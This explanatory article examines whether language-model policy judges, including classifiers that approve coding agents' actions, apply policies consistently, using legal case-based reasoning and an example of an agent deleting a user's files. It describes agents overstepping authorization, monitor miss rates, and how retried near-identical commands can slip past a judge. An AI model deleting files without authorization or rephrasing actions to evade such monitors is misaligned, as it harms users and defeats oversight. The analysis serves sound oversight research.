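# Can language model judges apply behavioral policies consistently across similar cases?

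## What is a policy judge, and what does consistency mean?

A policy judge is a language model that receives a written policy and a case and returns a verdict on whether the case violates the policy or complies with it. The case may be a forum post, a conversation with a chatbot, or a record of what an AI agent did on someone's computer. (An agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as by running commands or editing files.) Online platforms use policy judges to moderate content, and AI companies use them to check what other models write and do. The operator is whoever runs the judge. They supply the policy and decide how to act on the verdict.

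Developers of older moderation systems labeled thousands of posts as safe or unsafe and trained a classifier on the labels. Such a classifier is not given the policy, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It infers a boundary from the labeled posts, so a new policy requires retraining. A policy judge is given the policy text along with each case, so an operator can change a rule by editing a sentence. But this means the model interprets the policy anew each time, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will interpret the policy the same way in two similar cases.

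Suppose a policy consists of one sentence: "An AI agent must not delete or overwrite a user's files without authorization." A user tells a coding agent to "tidy up the project folder", and the agent deletes a subfolder called old_drafts. Whether this violates the policy depends on whether "tidy up" authorized the deletion, and the policy doesn't settle that. One would expect a judge to give inconsistent verdicts in close cases like this one.

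### From policy text to verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a policy judge that anyone can download and run, in two sizes, 120b and 20b. The operator starts by writing the policy as a prompt. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and a few short labeled examples close to the boundary. For the file policy, the definitions would have to state what counts as authorization, and one of the examples might be the old_drafts case with its correct label. The guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and warns against words like "generally" and "usually".

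The operator then sends the policy and the case together. The model writes out its reasoning, then its verdict. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The verdict can be just a 0 or 1, or a small record that also gives the rule violated, a confidence level and a short rationale.

The operator then decides what to do, such as removing the post, ranking it lower in a feed or sending it to a human reviewer. Because the model is slow and expensive for a classifier, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first in its own products and passes only the suspicious material to Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based. Other judges don't return a yes-or-no verdict. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, October 2026) presents PolicyLM-1.7B, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for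 each of several categories. An operator who wants a verdict from it has to pick a cutoff, and a tiny change in a score near the cutoff can reverse the verdict.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labeling tasks. In its description of the training, OpenAI mentions no reward for treating similar cases alike, so any consistency the tool has is presumably a by-product of learning to judge cases correctly.

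### How often the verdicts are right

The main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gave each model several policies at once. A model earned credit for an input only if its labels matched the reference labels for every policy.

| Model | Type | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | Policy judge, internal to OpenAI | 52.2% |
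| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Policy judge, open | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Policy judge, open | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | General-purpose, closed | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose, open | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | General-purpose, open | 32.1% |

The last two rows are the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made the two safeguard models, so the extra training added 11 to 14 points. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the number of policies. If each input came with ten policies and errors were independent, a judge that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score 46.3% overall. Without the number of policies, an operator can use the scores to rank models but not to work out how often a single verdict will be wrong. OpenAI also conceded that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat the model. The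 OpenAI guide reports a small but meaningful loss of accuracy when an operator adds more policies to the prompt, which suggests that a verdict under the file policy could change when an unrelated policy is added.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is a harder test. It pairs 1,000 conversations with policies of about 16 to 33 rules and requires the judge to identify the exact set of violated rules. When each rule stood alone, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b found the exact set in 38.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% when the policies contained exceptions and conditions. The second figure rose to 42.3% when the model judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already laid out, so most of the drop came from having to combine rules. GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model, scored 54.0% and 35.3% on the same two kinds of policy when given each policy in full, and 12.9% when the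 researchers rewrote the policies using made-up concepts.

The words "without authorization" create an exception in the file policy. Zhang and colleagues found that models often apply an exception because one phrase resembles its condition, even when the context rules it out. A judge could make this mistake with "tidy up", which resembles authorization.

More reasoning does not reliably improve a judge, and changing the effort setting is, for practical purposes, switching to a different judge. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with a new judge that decides for each policy whether to reason before giving a verdict. On policies held out from the new judge's training, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's F1 score (a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations that are flagged) fell from 86.7% at low effort to 77.7%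 at high effort. Its average time per case across all the paper's tests rose from 8 seconds to 63. In SafePyramid, GPT-5.5 improved with extra effort, gaining little on independent rules but 14.5 points on the hardest policies, on a score that gives credit for near misses.

### Judges that approve an agent's actions

Two systems released in 2026 face a question very close to the file-deletion one. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex used to ask the user before running risky commands, and users mostly clicked yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an acceptance rate of 93%. In auto mode, a classifier running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides instead. Willison (2026) noted the launch on March 24, 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A fixed part of the classifier's prompt covers how to work out what a command really does and what the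 user authorized. The prompt also has three slots where operators describe their trusted systems, block rules and exceptions. A quick first pass leans toward blocking, and only the actions it flags get a second look with written reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the record so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision.

The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something in the session as approval without checking whether it covered that action.

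OpenAI's counterpart is Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or denies the working agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, approved about 99% of the real actions that reached it and denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping. Companies and individual users can substitute their own policy text, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*. The working agent receives each denial with a rationale and an instruction to find a safer route or ask the user. Three denials in a row stop the agent's turn.

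These judges now stand in for people on a large scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that default for most subscribers in August 2026. It cited an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little at stake, so people may catch more in real work.

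Consistency matters in this setting because a denied agent may try again with a slightly different command, so the judge sees near-copies of one case in quick succession. If the judge denied each version with 90% probability, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would get through 27% of the time.

### Five things people call consistency

Researchers and vendors use the word for at least five properties, and a judge can have some of them without the others.

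| Property | What varies | What a consistent judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing: the operator submits the same policy and case again | Returns the same verdict |
| Rewording | The phrasing, with the meaning intact, such as "erase" for "delete" | Returns the same verdict |
| Agreement between judges | The judge: another model, or a person | Returns the verdict the other judge returned |
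| Like verdicts for like cases | Details that should not matter, such as the subfolder's name being drafts_2019 | Returns the same verdict |
| Response to a relevant change | A fact that decides the matter: the user wrote "delete old_drafts" | Changes the verdict |

Repetition is the most basic of these, because if a judge gives different answers to identical input, that noise will affect every other comparison too. Agreement depends on the policy as well as the judges, since two careful readers can disagree about how to apply a vague rule. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026), a workshop announcement from a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, lists such disagreement among the problems to test.

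Unlike the other rows, the last two require an account of which differences count. Researchers in AI and Law, a field that builds formal models of legal reasoning, provide one based on factors, which are recurring kinds of fact that favor one side. A relevant fact does not always change the verdict. If the agent had also ignored an explicit "don't touch old_drafts", that fact would be highly relevant but would only confirm a violation.

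### Flip rate and kappa

The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes after a change that should not affect it. If an operator rewords the file policy, reruns 200 cases and sees 14 verdicts change, the flip rate is 7%. The total number of violations can hide these flips. If seven verdicts move each way, the total stays the same even though the judge now flags some different people.

A flip rate needs to be compared with how often verdicts change when the operator reruns identical text. If that baseline is 6%, a 7% flip rate after rewording is almost no evidence that the wording matters. The flip rate also depends on how many cases are close calls. If 50 of 1,000 cases are close, and half of those flip while all other verdicts stay the same, the overall rate is 2.5%, but people with close cases face a 50% chance of a flipped verdict.

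The flip rate also sets a minimum for the error rate. If a case has one right answer and the judge has given both possible verdicts, one of them is wrong. A flip rate of 7% between two versions therefore means an average error rate of at least 3.5%. The flip rate doesn't set a maximum, because a judge that never flips can still be wrong about every case.

For agreement between judges, the plain percentage misleads when violations are rare. Suppose two judges each flag 10 of 100 cases and share 5 of those flags. Both flag 5 cases, each flags 5 that the other clears, and both clear the remaining 85, so they agree on 90%. But two judges who flagged 10% of cases at random would already agree on most of them. Kappa corrects for this:

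$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge flags. Both judges would flag a case by chance 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would clear it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so $p_e$ = 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. If each judge had flagged 50 cases, with 45 flagged by both, they would still have agreed on 90% of cases, but kappa would have been 0.80.

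Judges of agent actions are an extreme case of this. If two reviewers each independently denied a random 1% of actions, they would agree on about 98% of them, but their kappa would be zero.

### Consistent and wrong

A judge that treats every request to tidy up as permission to delete anything would return "compliant" for old_drafts every time, under any paraphrase and for any folder name. It would be consistent but, on most readings of "authorization", wrong. The misses that Anthropic described look partly like this. They share a cause, so the same mistake is likely to recur whenever a session contains a vague request.

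A judge that returns "compliant" for every case passes the tests of repetition, rewording and like cases, with a flip rate of zero on each. It agrees perfectly with any copy of itself, and 90% of the time with a judge that flags one case in ten. Kappa is exactly zero in the second comparison, which reveals the problem, but it is undefined in the first because the formula divides zero by zero. Only testing whether the verdict responds to a relevant change detects this judge every time.

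Real models tend toward this behavior. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow rules that an operator adds or removes at run time, using the same content under different policies. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model, was right on 94.4% of the items that were safe before and after the change, but on only 38.0% of those that a new rule had made unsafe. A judge that always answered "safe" would have scored 100% and 0%. The paper's own system, trained on cases whose labels change with the rules, scored 91.6% and 57.0% in its slower reasoning mode.

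Two other papers suggest a cause. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that models asked to judge images often recognize risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy. *LPG* (2026) reports that models reasoning in free form tend to skim the policy text and fall back on safety habits from training. A judge that makes little use of the policy's text can do very well on a rewording test, because changes to the text are likely to have little effect on its decisions.

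## How do AI and Law researchers compare cases?

To test whether a judge treats like cases alike, someone has to decide which cases are alike. Comparing the wording of the records works badly. Suppose an agent uses the same command to delete the same subfolder in two sessions. In one session the user had asked for a clean-up, and in the other the user had written "check with me before you delete anything" an hour earlier. The two records could match almost word for word, yet most people would want different verdicts. A case in which an agent overwrites a spreadsheet after a similar warning should be grouped with the second session, even though the two records share few words.

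Courts have the same difficulty. Anglo-American courts follow *stare decisis*, the principle that similar cases should receive similar decisions. But the principle includes no test of similarity, as Rissland, Ashley and Branting observed in *Case-based reasoning and law* (2005). What counts as similar can depend on the outcome one wants. In one famous line of cases, judges treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as similar to a car because each had a hidden danger.

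Researchers in AI and Law tried to write down the features that make two cases alike for a legal purpose, so that a program could compare them.

### HYPO: dimensions and three-step arguments

In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that argues about American trade secret law. Roughly, the plaintiff (the side that sues) wins a trade secret case if its secret information was valuable and reasonably well guarded, and if the defendant got it by improper means or by breaking a confidence. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) presented HYPO as a method for fields that lack strong causal theories or well-understood regularities, where past cases have to show which facts deserve weight.

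HYPO compares cases along dimensions, which are aspects of a case that favor one side more strongly the further they move in one direction. One dimension is the number of people to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret. The plaintiff's case is strongest with no disclosures and gets weaker with each one. According to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021), HYPO had thirteen dimensions, ten of which could take only two values. Bribery, for example, either helped the plaintiff or didn't apply.

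Given a new case, HYPO works out which dimensions apply, retrieves the stored cases that share at least one of them, and ranks those cases by how "on point" they are. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of dimensions that precedents A and B share with the new case, then A is more on point than B only when

$$S_B \subsetneq S_A$$

that is, when A shares everything that B shares and something more. A precedent that shares bribery and disclosures outranks one that shares only bribery. It doesn't outrank one that shares only security measures, although it shares more dimensions. Counting would assume that every dimension is worth the same, and the inclusion rule avoids that assumption at the price of leaving many pairs unranked.

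HYPO then builds an argument in three steps:

1. One side cites the most on-point precedent that went its way and asks for the same outcome.
2. The opponent distinguishes the precedent by pointing to a relevant difference, or cites a counterexample, which is a case at least as on point that went the other way.
3. The first side rebuts, for instance by distinguishing the counterexample or by showing that its own weakness wasn't fatal in some earlier case.

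HYPO, named for the hypotheticals it creates, can also test an argument by changing the facts of a case, for example so that the plaintiff had told a thousand people instead of ten.

*Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988) describes HYPO's reasoning as adversarial. Prakken, who works on formal models of legal argument, notes that HYPO and its successor CATO generated debates without computing an outcome. In HYPO's case, this was partly because it had 33 stored cases, far too few to fit a statistical boundary between wins and losses. Because HYPO doesn't compute an outcome, it can show which comparisons a fair judge would have to consider, but it can't be used to mark a verdict right or wrong. Later researchers added formal rules for when a precedent binds.

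### CATO: factors and their hierarchy

Ashley's student Vincent Aleven built CATO in the 1990s to teach law students to argue with cases. CATO uses factors instead of dimensions. A factor is either present or absent, and it always favors the same side. CATO has 26 factors, 13 for each side. One factor favoring the plaintiff is that the defendant bribed an employee, and one favoring the defendant is that the plaintiff disclosed the secret in a public forum.

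The absence of a factor usually favors neither side. For example, the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant. Security measures are the exception. CATO has one factor for plaintiffs who took them and another for plaintiffs who took none, because judges had explicitly treated a complete lack of security as a point for the defendant. A plaintiff who took only weak measures may get neither factor.

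When cases are represented as lists of factors, a program can work out which differences between them an opponent can use. Suppose the plaintiff cites a precedent that a plaintiff won. The defendant can point to a pro-plaintiff factor that the precedent has and the new case lacks, or to a pro-defendant factor that the new case has and the precedent lacks. Any other difference leaves the new case at least as strong for the plaintiff as the precedent was, so it gives no reason to depart from the precedent.

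Some of these usable differences are still trivial. If the defendant in the precedent deceived someone and the defendant in the new case bribed someone, the missing deception is technically a distinction, but few judges would care. CATO handles this with a hierarchy that groups its 26 factors under more abstract ones. Bribery and deception both fall under "improper means", so the plaintiff can downplay the difference by substituting one for the other. The plaintiff can also downplay an extra pro-defendant factor by pointing to a pro-plaintiff factor that cancels it. Both moves require the two factors to share an ancestor in the hierarchy, and Bench-Capon notes that a closer ancestor makes the move more persuasive. If no related factor is available, the opponent can emphasize the difference. Ashley and Aleven added in *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) that CATO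 blocks an interpretation when other factors strongly contradict it.

Rissland and colleagues report that, in a controlled experiment, CATO taught the basic skills of arguing with cases as well as an accomplished human instructor. This is decent evidence that the scheme captures how lawyers argue, but weaker evidence about whether the arguments lead to correct decisions.

### A lemonade recipe and a cockpit window

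Two disputes decided in 1987 illustrate the method. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, an Alabama court protected the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The defendants had argued that others could easily duplicate it, and the court said this should be weighed but didn't defeat the claim on its own. In *Boeing v. Sierracin*, a cockpit window supplier named Sierracin kept making the windows for the spare-parts market after Boeing declined to renew its contracts. Sierracin had signed over 270 contracts with Boeing that contained a confidentiality clause.

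A text comparison would find almost nothing in common between a cocktail and an aircraft window. Bench-Capon assigns them these factors, with the warning that the analysis is his own illustration and not something to rely on in court:

| Factor | Favors | *Mason* (plaintiff won) | *Boeing* (new case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
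| Defendant knew it was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff's product was unique | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| Others could reverse-engineer the information | Defendant | Yes | No |
| Plaintiff disclosed it to outsiders | Defendant | No | Yes |
| Plaintiff restricted what outsiders could disclose | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| The two sides' products were identical | Plaintiff | No | Yes |

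Suppose Boeing's lawyers had cited *Mason*, relying on the three shared factors. Sierracin could have distinguished the case by pointing out that Mason took security measures and hadn't told outsiders. It could also have cited *Sandlin v. Johnson*, a 1945 case in which the plaintiff lost after disclosing the information both in negotiations and to outsiders, as Boeing had. Sierracin could not have used the difference over reverse engineering, because that makes Boeing's case stronger than Mason's.

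The court found for Boeing, whose best rebuttal relies on the restrictions on outsiders. These restrictions cancel the disclosures to outsiders, and they can substitute for Mason's security measures because both are ways of keeping a secret. Boeing could then distinguish *Sandlin*, for which Bench-Capon lists neither restrictions on outsiders nor a defendant who knew the information was confidential.

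Boeing's lawyers could also have cited *Laser Industries v. Eder*, which shares five of the Boeing case's six factors. It doesn't share the sixth, a unique product, so HYPO's inclusion rule ranks neither precedent above the other.

### Dividing a case into issues

Lawyers usually break a case into issues rather than weigh it all at once. The issues at the top of CATO's hierarchy include whether the information was valuable, whether its owner kept it secret, and whether the defendant used improper means. Each factor bears on one or two of these issues, and a fixed rule combines the answers.

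Comparing cases issue by issue removes many irrelevant differences. If nobody disputes that the defendant acted improperly, it doesn't matter whether the impropriety was a bribe or a lie. Bench-Capon counts an issue as contested when there are factors favoring each side, which reduces *Boeing* to two questions. The first is whether the restrictions made up for the disclosures to outsiders. The second is whether Sierracin's knowledge that the information was confidential outweighed Boeing's disclosure of it in negotiations. On the second question, *Laser Industries* had already favored the plaintiff in 1983. For the first, Bench-Capon cites *Trandes v. Atkinson*, which also favored the plaintiff but dates from 1993, too late for Boeing's lawyers to have used it.

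Dividing a case into separate issues greatly reduces the number of precedents needed. Twenty-six factors that can each be present or absent allow $2^{26}$ combinations, about 67 million, which is more than any collection of precedents could cover. In Bench-Capon's tree of issues, each question depends on at most five items, so it has at most $2^5 = 32$ combinations. He estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle every question in the tree, assuming that the precedents are correct and that nobody disputes which factors are present.

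Prediction experiments support the same conclusion. Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley built a program called IBP, which decides each issue separately and then combines the results. On 184 trade secret cases, it predicted 91.8% of outcomes correctly, compared with 77% for a version of CATO. This comparison somewhat overstates IBP's advantage, because Aleven designed CATO for teaching and the version tested abstained on 22 of the cases.

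### Factors for the file policy

The same method works for the rule against deleting a user's files without authorization. Six factors are enough for an example:

| Factor | Favors | Issue |
|---|---|---|
| V1: the files were in current use | Violation | Could the user lose work? |
| V2: the user had asked to be consulted before deletions | Violation | Did the user permit this? |
| V3: the agent did not report the deletion | Violation | Could the user lose work? |
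| C1: the user had asked for a clean-up of that folder | Compliance | Did the user permit this? |
| C2: the agent had created the files | Compliance | Did the user permit this? |
| C3: the agent made a backup first | Compliance | Could the user lose work? |

V3 belongs with loss because a user who doesn't know about a deletion may not recover the files in time.

Now add some detail to the old_drafts case. The user asks the agent to tidy up the project folder. The agent copies old_drafts to a backup, deletes the original and mentions neither step. The user had been editing one of the drafts that morning. Two earlier verdicts are on record:

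| Case | Verdict | For compliance | For violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads: the agent cleared out temporary files it had made and didn't report it | Compliant | C1, C2 | V3 |
| Reports: the agent deleted a spreadsheet in daily use during a clean-up and told the user | Violation | C1 | V1 |
| old_drafts | Undecided | C1, C3 | V1, V3 |

The side arguing for compliance cites the Downloads case, in which the user had also asked for a clean-up, the agent had also failed to report a deletion, and the verdict was "compliant".

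The other side distinguishes Downloads by pointing out that those files were the agent's own and that nobody was using them. It also cites Reports as a counterexample. Reports shares C1 and V1 with the new case, while Downloads shares C1 and V3, so neither is more on point than the other.

In rebuttal, the compliance side relies on the backup. The backup cancels V1, since both concern the loss of work, and it distinguishes Reports, where the agent made no backup. But the backup is a poor substitute for C2. Whether the agent had created the files bears on permission, and a copy stored elsewhere doesn't change what the user permitted. The compliance side has answered one distinction and the counterexample, and it has no good answer to the remaining distinction. (A fourth step would probably point out that a user who hasn't heard about the deletion won't go looking for the backup.)

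A HYPO-style hypothetical shows how close the case is. If the user had also asked to be consulted before deletions, V2 would give the other side a further distinction on permission, and the backup would not rebut it either.

### Values and purposes

Factors alone don't determine whether the remaining distinction is important enough to change the verdict. *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* (Bench-Capon and Sartor, 2003) criticizes HYPO and similar systems for finding the differences between cases without justifying why a difference is significant or insignificant. CATO's hierarchy helps, but the user still has to decide whether the argument is convincing.

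To address this, they ask why each factor counts. They describe a factor as a triple $\langle f, o, v \rangle$, in which the factor $f$ favors the outcome $o$ because deciding that way promotes the value $v$. When a court lets one group of factors outweigh another, it reveals a preference between the values behind them. That preference can guide decisions in cases that no precedent matches.

They illustrate this with three old disputes over wild animals. In *Pierson v. Post*, a hunter was chasing a fox when someone else killed and took it. The hunter lost because he had never possessed the fox. Requiring possession draws a clear line, which discourages lawsuits. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, a man who made his living by luring ducks to his own pond won against a neighbor who had scared them away out of malice. He hadn't possessed the ducks either, so the decision put productive work and property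 rights ahead of keeping a clear line to discourage lawsuits.

In *Young v. Hitchens*, a fisherman was closing his nets around some fish when a rival sped in and caught them. *Keeble* doesn't settle this case, because the plaintiff wasn't on his own land and the defendant was also earning a living. The values suggest that the defendant should win, as he did, because a decision for either side promotes productive work, but a decision for the defendant also discourages lawsuits. Three cases are too few to test a theory, especially when the researchers chose the factors and values knowing how each case had ended.

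Besides breaking ties, values determine which factors are relevant under the file policy. The policy's text mentions only authorization. Neither a backup (C3) nor a report made after the deletion (V3) authorizes anything, so these factors are relevant only if the policy also exists to protect users from losing work. If that is its main purpose, the Downloads deletion was compliant because losing temporary files does no harm, and the backup makes losing old_drafts nearly harmless too. C3 can then substitute for C2 after all, which favors compliance. If the main purpose is to keep users in control of their files, the Downloads deletion was compliant because the files were never really the user's, and the absence of C2 in the old_drafts case is a strong reason to find a violation. The operator could settle this by adding a sentence to the policy about its purpose.

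### Does choosing the factors decide the case?

The main objection to these methods is that the hard judgments come before the comparison starts. A human analyst reads the facts and lists the factors, and CATO receives only the list. Bench-Capon and Sartor accept that factor descriptions are not "written on" the cases and that applying them takes interpretation.

In *Boeing*, for example, Sierracin signed hundreds of contracts with a clause in which it agreed not to disclose the information. CATO has a pro-plaintiff factor for such agreements, but Bench-Capon's list for *Boeing* leaves it out and treats the agreements as restrictions on outsiders. Another analyst might reasonably include the factor, and might also count the contracts as security measures. One of Sierracin's two distinctions would then disappear before anyone had argued about it.

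Many factors are also matters of degree. The *Restatement of Torts*, the summary of American law on which CATO's factors are largely based, refers to the "extent" of security measures and the "ease or difficulty" of copying. Almost anything can be reverse-engineered with enough effort, so whoever marks information as reverse-engineerable has chosen a threshold for how easy that must be.

The same problem is worse for the file policy. Most of the original dispute is about whether a request to tidy up the project folder counts as a request to clean up old_drafts, which is inside it, and marking C1 as present decides that question in the agent's favor. The list of factors can also be incomplete. None of the six covers whether the agent could have moved the files to the trash instead of deleting them, so two cases that differ only in that respect count as identical.

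IBP's 91.8% accuracy depended on factors that people had assigned. Brüninghaus and Ashley also wrote a program, SMILE, to find the factors in written case summaries, and accuracy was closer to 70% using SMILE's factors. Researchers have since tried using language models to find factors.

One reply, which Bench-Capon favors, is to let people argue about which factors are present before they compare cases. Precedents can help at this first stage by marking the points on a scale at which a factor starts or stops applying, an idea he takes from the researcher Adam Rigoni. Suppose earlier verdicts counted files opened within the past week as "in current use" but not files untouched for a year. A judge considering a file opened last month then knows that the cutoff lies somewhere between a week and a year. This narrows the question, but it requires decided cases for each factor that is a matter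 of degree.

Another reply is that someone makes these choices whether or not they write them down. A judge who decides on an overall impression has also taken a view on what "tidy up" covers. With a list of factors, two people who disagree about old_drafts can find out that they disagree only about C1, which helps an operator who wants to repair the policy. The list helps the agent's user less if it misdescribes what happened.

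Values give some protection against arbitrary lists of factors, because each factor has to promote a purpose of the policy, and a folder's name doesn't. But Bench-Capon and Sartor's model starts from factors that someone has already assigned to each case, so it can't correct a misreading of the facts. Two operators could also apply different lists with perfect consistency and reach opposite verdicts on old_drafts.

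## When does one decision commit a judge to the next?

HYPO and CATO produce the arguments each side can draw from past cases, but neither determines who should win. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, Horty (2011) asked how a court's decision about one set of facts can constrain a later court facing different facts while still leaving it some freedom. His answer has two versions, a result model and a reason model. Both describe cases by their factors and identify the new cases in which only one verdict is compatible with past decisions.

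Suppose an operator's record under the file policy contains one precedent, A. In A, the user asked the agent to clean up a folder (C1) but to check before deleting anything (V2). The agent deleted a file the user was working on (V1), and the judge found a violation.

### The result model

In the result model, the verdict on A means that V1 and V2 together outweigh C1. Any new case that is at least as strong for a violation must then get the same verdict. A case is "at least as strong" if it has every factor that favored the precedent's outcome and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Write $F^{s}$ for the factors in case $F$ that favor outcome $s$, and $F^{\bar{s}}$ for those that favor the other outcome. In a simplified form of the condition in *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024), a precedent $F$ with outcome $s$ forces the outcome $s$ in a new case $G$ when

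$$F^{s} \subseteq G^{s} \quad \text{and} \quad G^{\bar{s}} \subseteq F^{\bar{s}}$$

This is the a fortiori constraint, and it is a weak requirement. Suppose another agent does what the agent in A did and also fails to report the deletion, so that the factors are V1, V2, V3 and C1. The extra factor only strengthens the case for a violation, so a judge bound by A must find a violation here too. A judge who cleared this agent would have to believe that not reporting a deletion makes it more acceptable.

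Now suppose the agent made a backup first (V1, V2, C1 and C3). The verdict on A doesn't settle whether V1 and V2 outweigh C1 and C3 together, so the judge can distinguish A and find compliance, or can still find a violation. The model sets no standard for how good the distinction must be, so any opposing factor that the precedent lacked is enough, however weak.

The judge is also free to decide either way if the user had asked to be consulted but wasn't using the file (V2 and C1), because V1 is missing and may have decided the outcome in A.

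The old_drafts case is free too if Downloads and Reports are the only precedents, since the judge can distinguish both.

### The reason model

Judges often explain their verdicts, and the result model ignores the explanation. In the reason model, a precedent consists of its factors, its outcome and a reason, which is the set of factors that the judge treated as sufficient for the outcome. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, give a compact definition of what such a decision commits a judge to. A decision $c$ with facts $F$, reason $X$ and outcome $s$ creates a preference between sets of factors. If the factors in $Y$ favor $s$ and those in $Y'$ favor the other outcome, then

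$$Y' <_c Y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad Y' \subseteq F^{\bar{s}} \ \text{ and } \ X \subseteq Y$$

The reason for a decision outweighs all the opposing factors in the case put together. Any set that includes the reason therefore outweighs any selection of those factors. A case base is inconsistent if its decisions imply that each of two sets outweighs the other. In a new case, the judge has to choose a verdict and a reason that keep the case base consistent.

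Suppose the judge in A wrote that the agent broke the policy because the user had told it to ask first. The judge's reason is then V2 alone, so the decision ranks V2 above C1. In the case with only V2 and C1, the judge could find compliance only because of C1, but that would rank C1 above V2 and contradict A. Under the reason model, the judge must therefore find a violation, although under the result model the judge could decide either way. If the judge in A had given V1 as the reason, or V1 and V2 together, the judge could still decide either way in the new case under the reason model.

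An operator can check for conflicts without listing every preference because, by definition, two opposite verdicts conflict exactly when the reason for each is present in the other case. In the backup case, the judge can still find compliance, but its reason has to include the backup. If it cited only the clean-up request, the verdict would conflict with A, where the user had made the same request and the judge found a violation.

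The reason the judge chooses also determines which later cases the new decision covers. If the judge clears the agent in the backup case solely because of the backup, it must later clear any agent that made a backup and reported the deletion, even if the user never asked for a clean-up. If the judge relies on both the backup and the clean-up request, the decision covers only cases that have both.

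Liu and colleagues treat the result model as the special case of the reason model in which the reason includes every factor that favors the outcome. Later cases are more likely to contain a smaller reason, so the reason model forces every decision that the result model forces, and often more. Of the 64 possible combinations of six factors, Precedent A settles 4 under the result model and 8 under the reason model if the reason was V2.

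That extra reach is useful only if the judge's stated reasons are the ones that produced its verdict. A policy judge such as gpt-oss-safeguard can return a short rationale, which an operator could translate into factors. But if the rationale gives other reasons, the operator will record a preference that didn't affect the decision. The result model needs only factors and verdicts, so it is the safer choice for checking a large log.

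### Counting conflicts in a log

An operator can use the result model to test a judge's past verdicts for consistency without knowing the correct answers. The operator finds every pair in which one case supports the other's verdict at least as strongly as the other case does. Both cases should then have the same verdict. The conflict rate is the share of these pairs with different verdicts.

Here is a small invented log:

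| Case | For violation | For compliance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (precedent A) | V1, V2 | C1 | Violation |
| 2 | V1, V2, V3 | C1 | Violation |
| 3 | V1, V2 | C1, C3 | Compliant |
| 4 | V2 | C1 | Compliant |
| 5 (Downloads) | V3 | C1, C2 | Compliant |
| 6 | V1 | C1, C3 | Violation |

Six cases make 15 pairs. In six of the pairs, neither case is stronger overall. Cases 4 and 6, for example, each have a violation factor that the other lacks. In five more pairs, the case with the stronger evidence of a violation was judged a violation and the weaker one compliant. That is what one would expect, and neither verdict commits the judge to the other. The remaining four pairs are the ones that count:

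| Pair | Why the verdicts should match | Do they? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Case 2 adds V3 to a violation | Yes |
| 6 and 1 | Case 1 adds V2 to a violation and has no backup | Yes |
| 6 and 2 | Case 2 adds V2 and V3 to a violation and has no backup | Yes |
| 6 and 3 | Case 3 adds V2 to a violation | No |

The conflict rate is 1 in 4. If the reason in case 1 was V2 alone, case 4 also conflicts with it, and the rate rises to 2 in 5 (assuming that each of the other reasons includes every factor that favors its outcome).

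In case 3, the judge cleared an agent that had ignored a request to check first. In case 6, the judge found a violation even though there had been no such request. If the list of factors is complete, at least one of these verdicts is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. The old_drafts case has all the factors of case 6 plus an unreported deletion, so it is a violation if the verdict in case 6 was right and remains undecided if that verdict was wrong.

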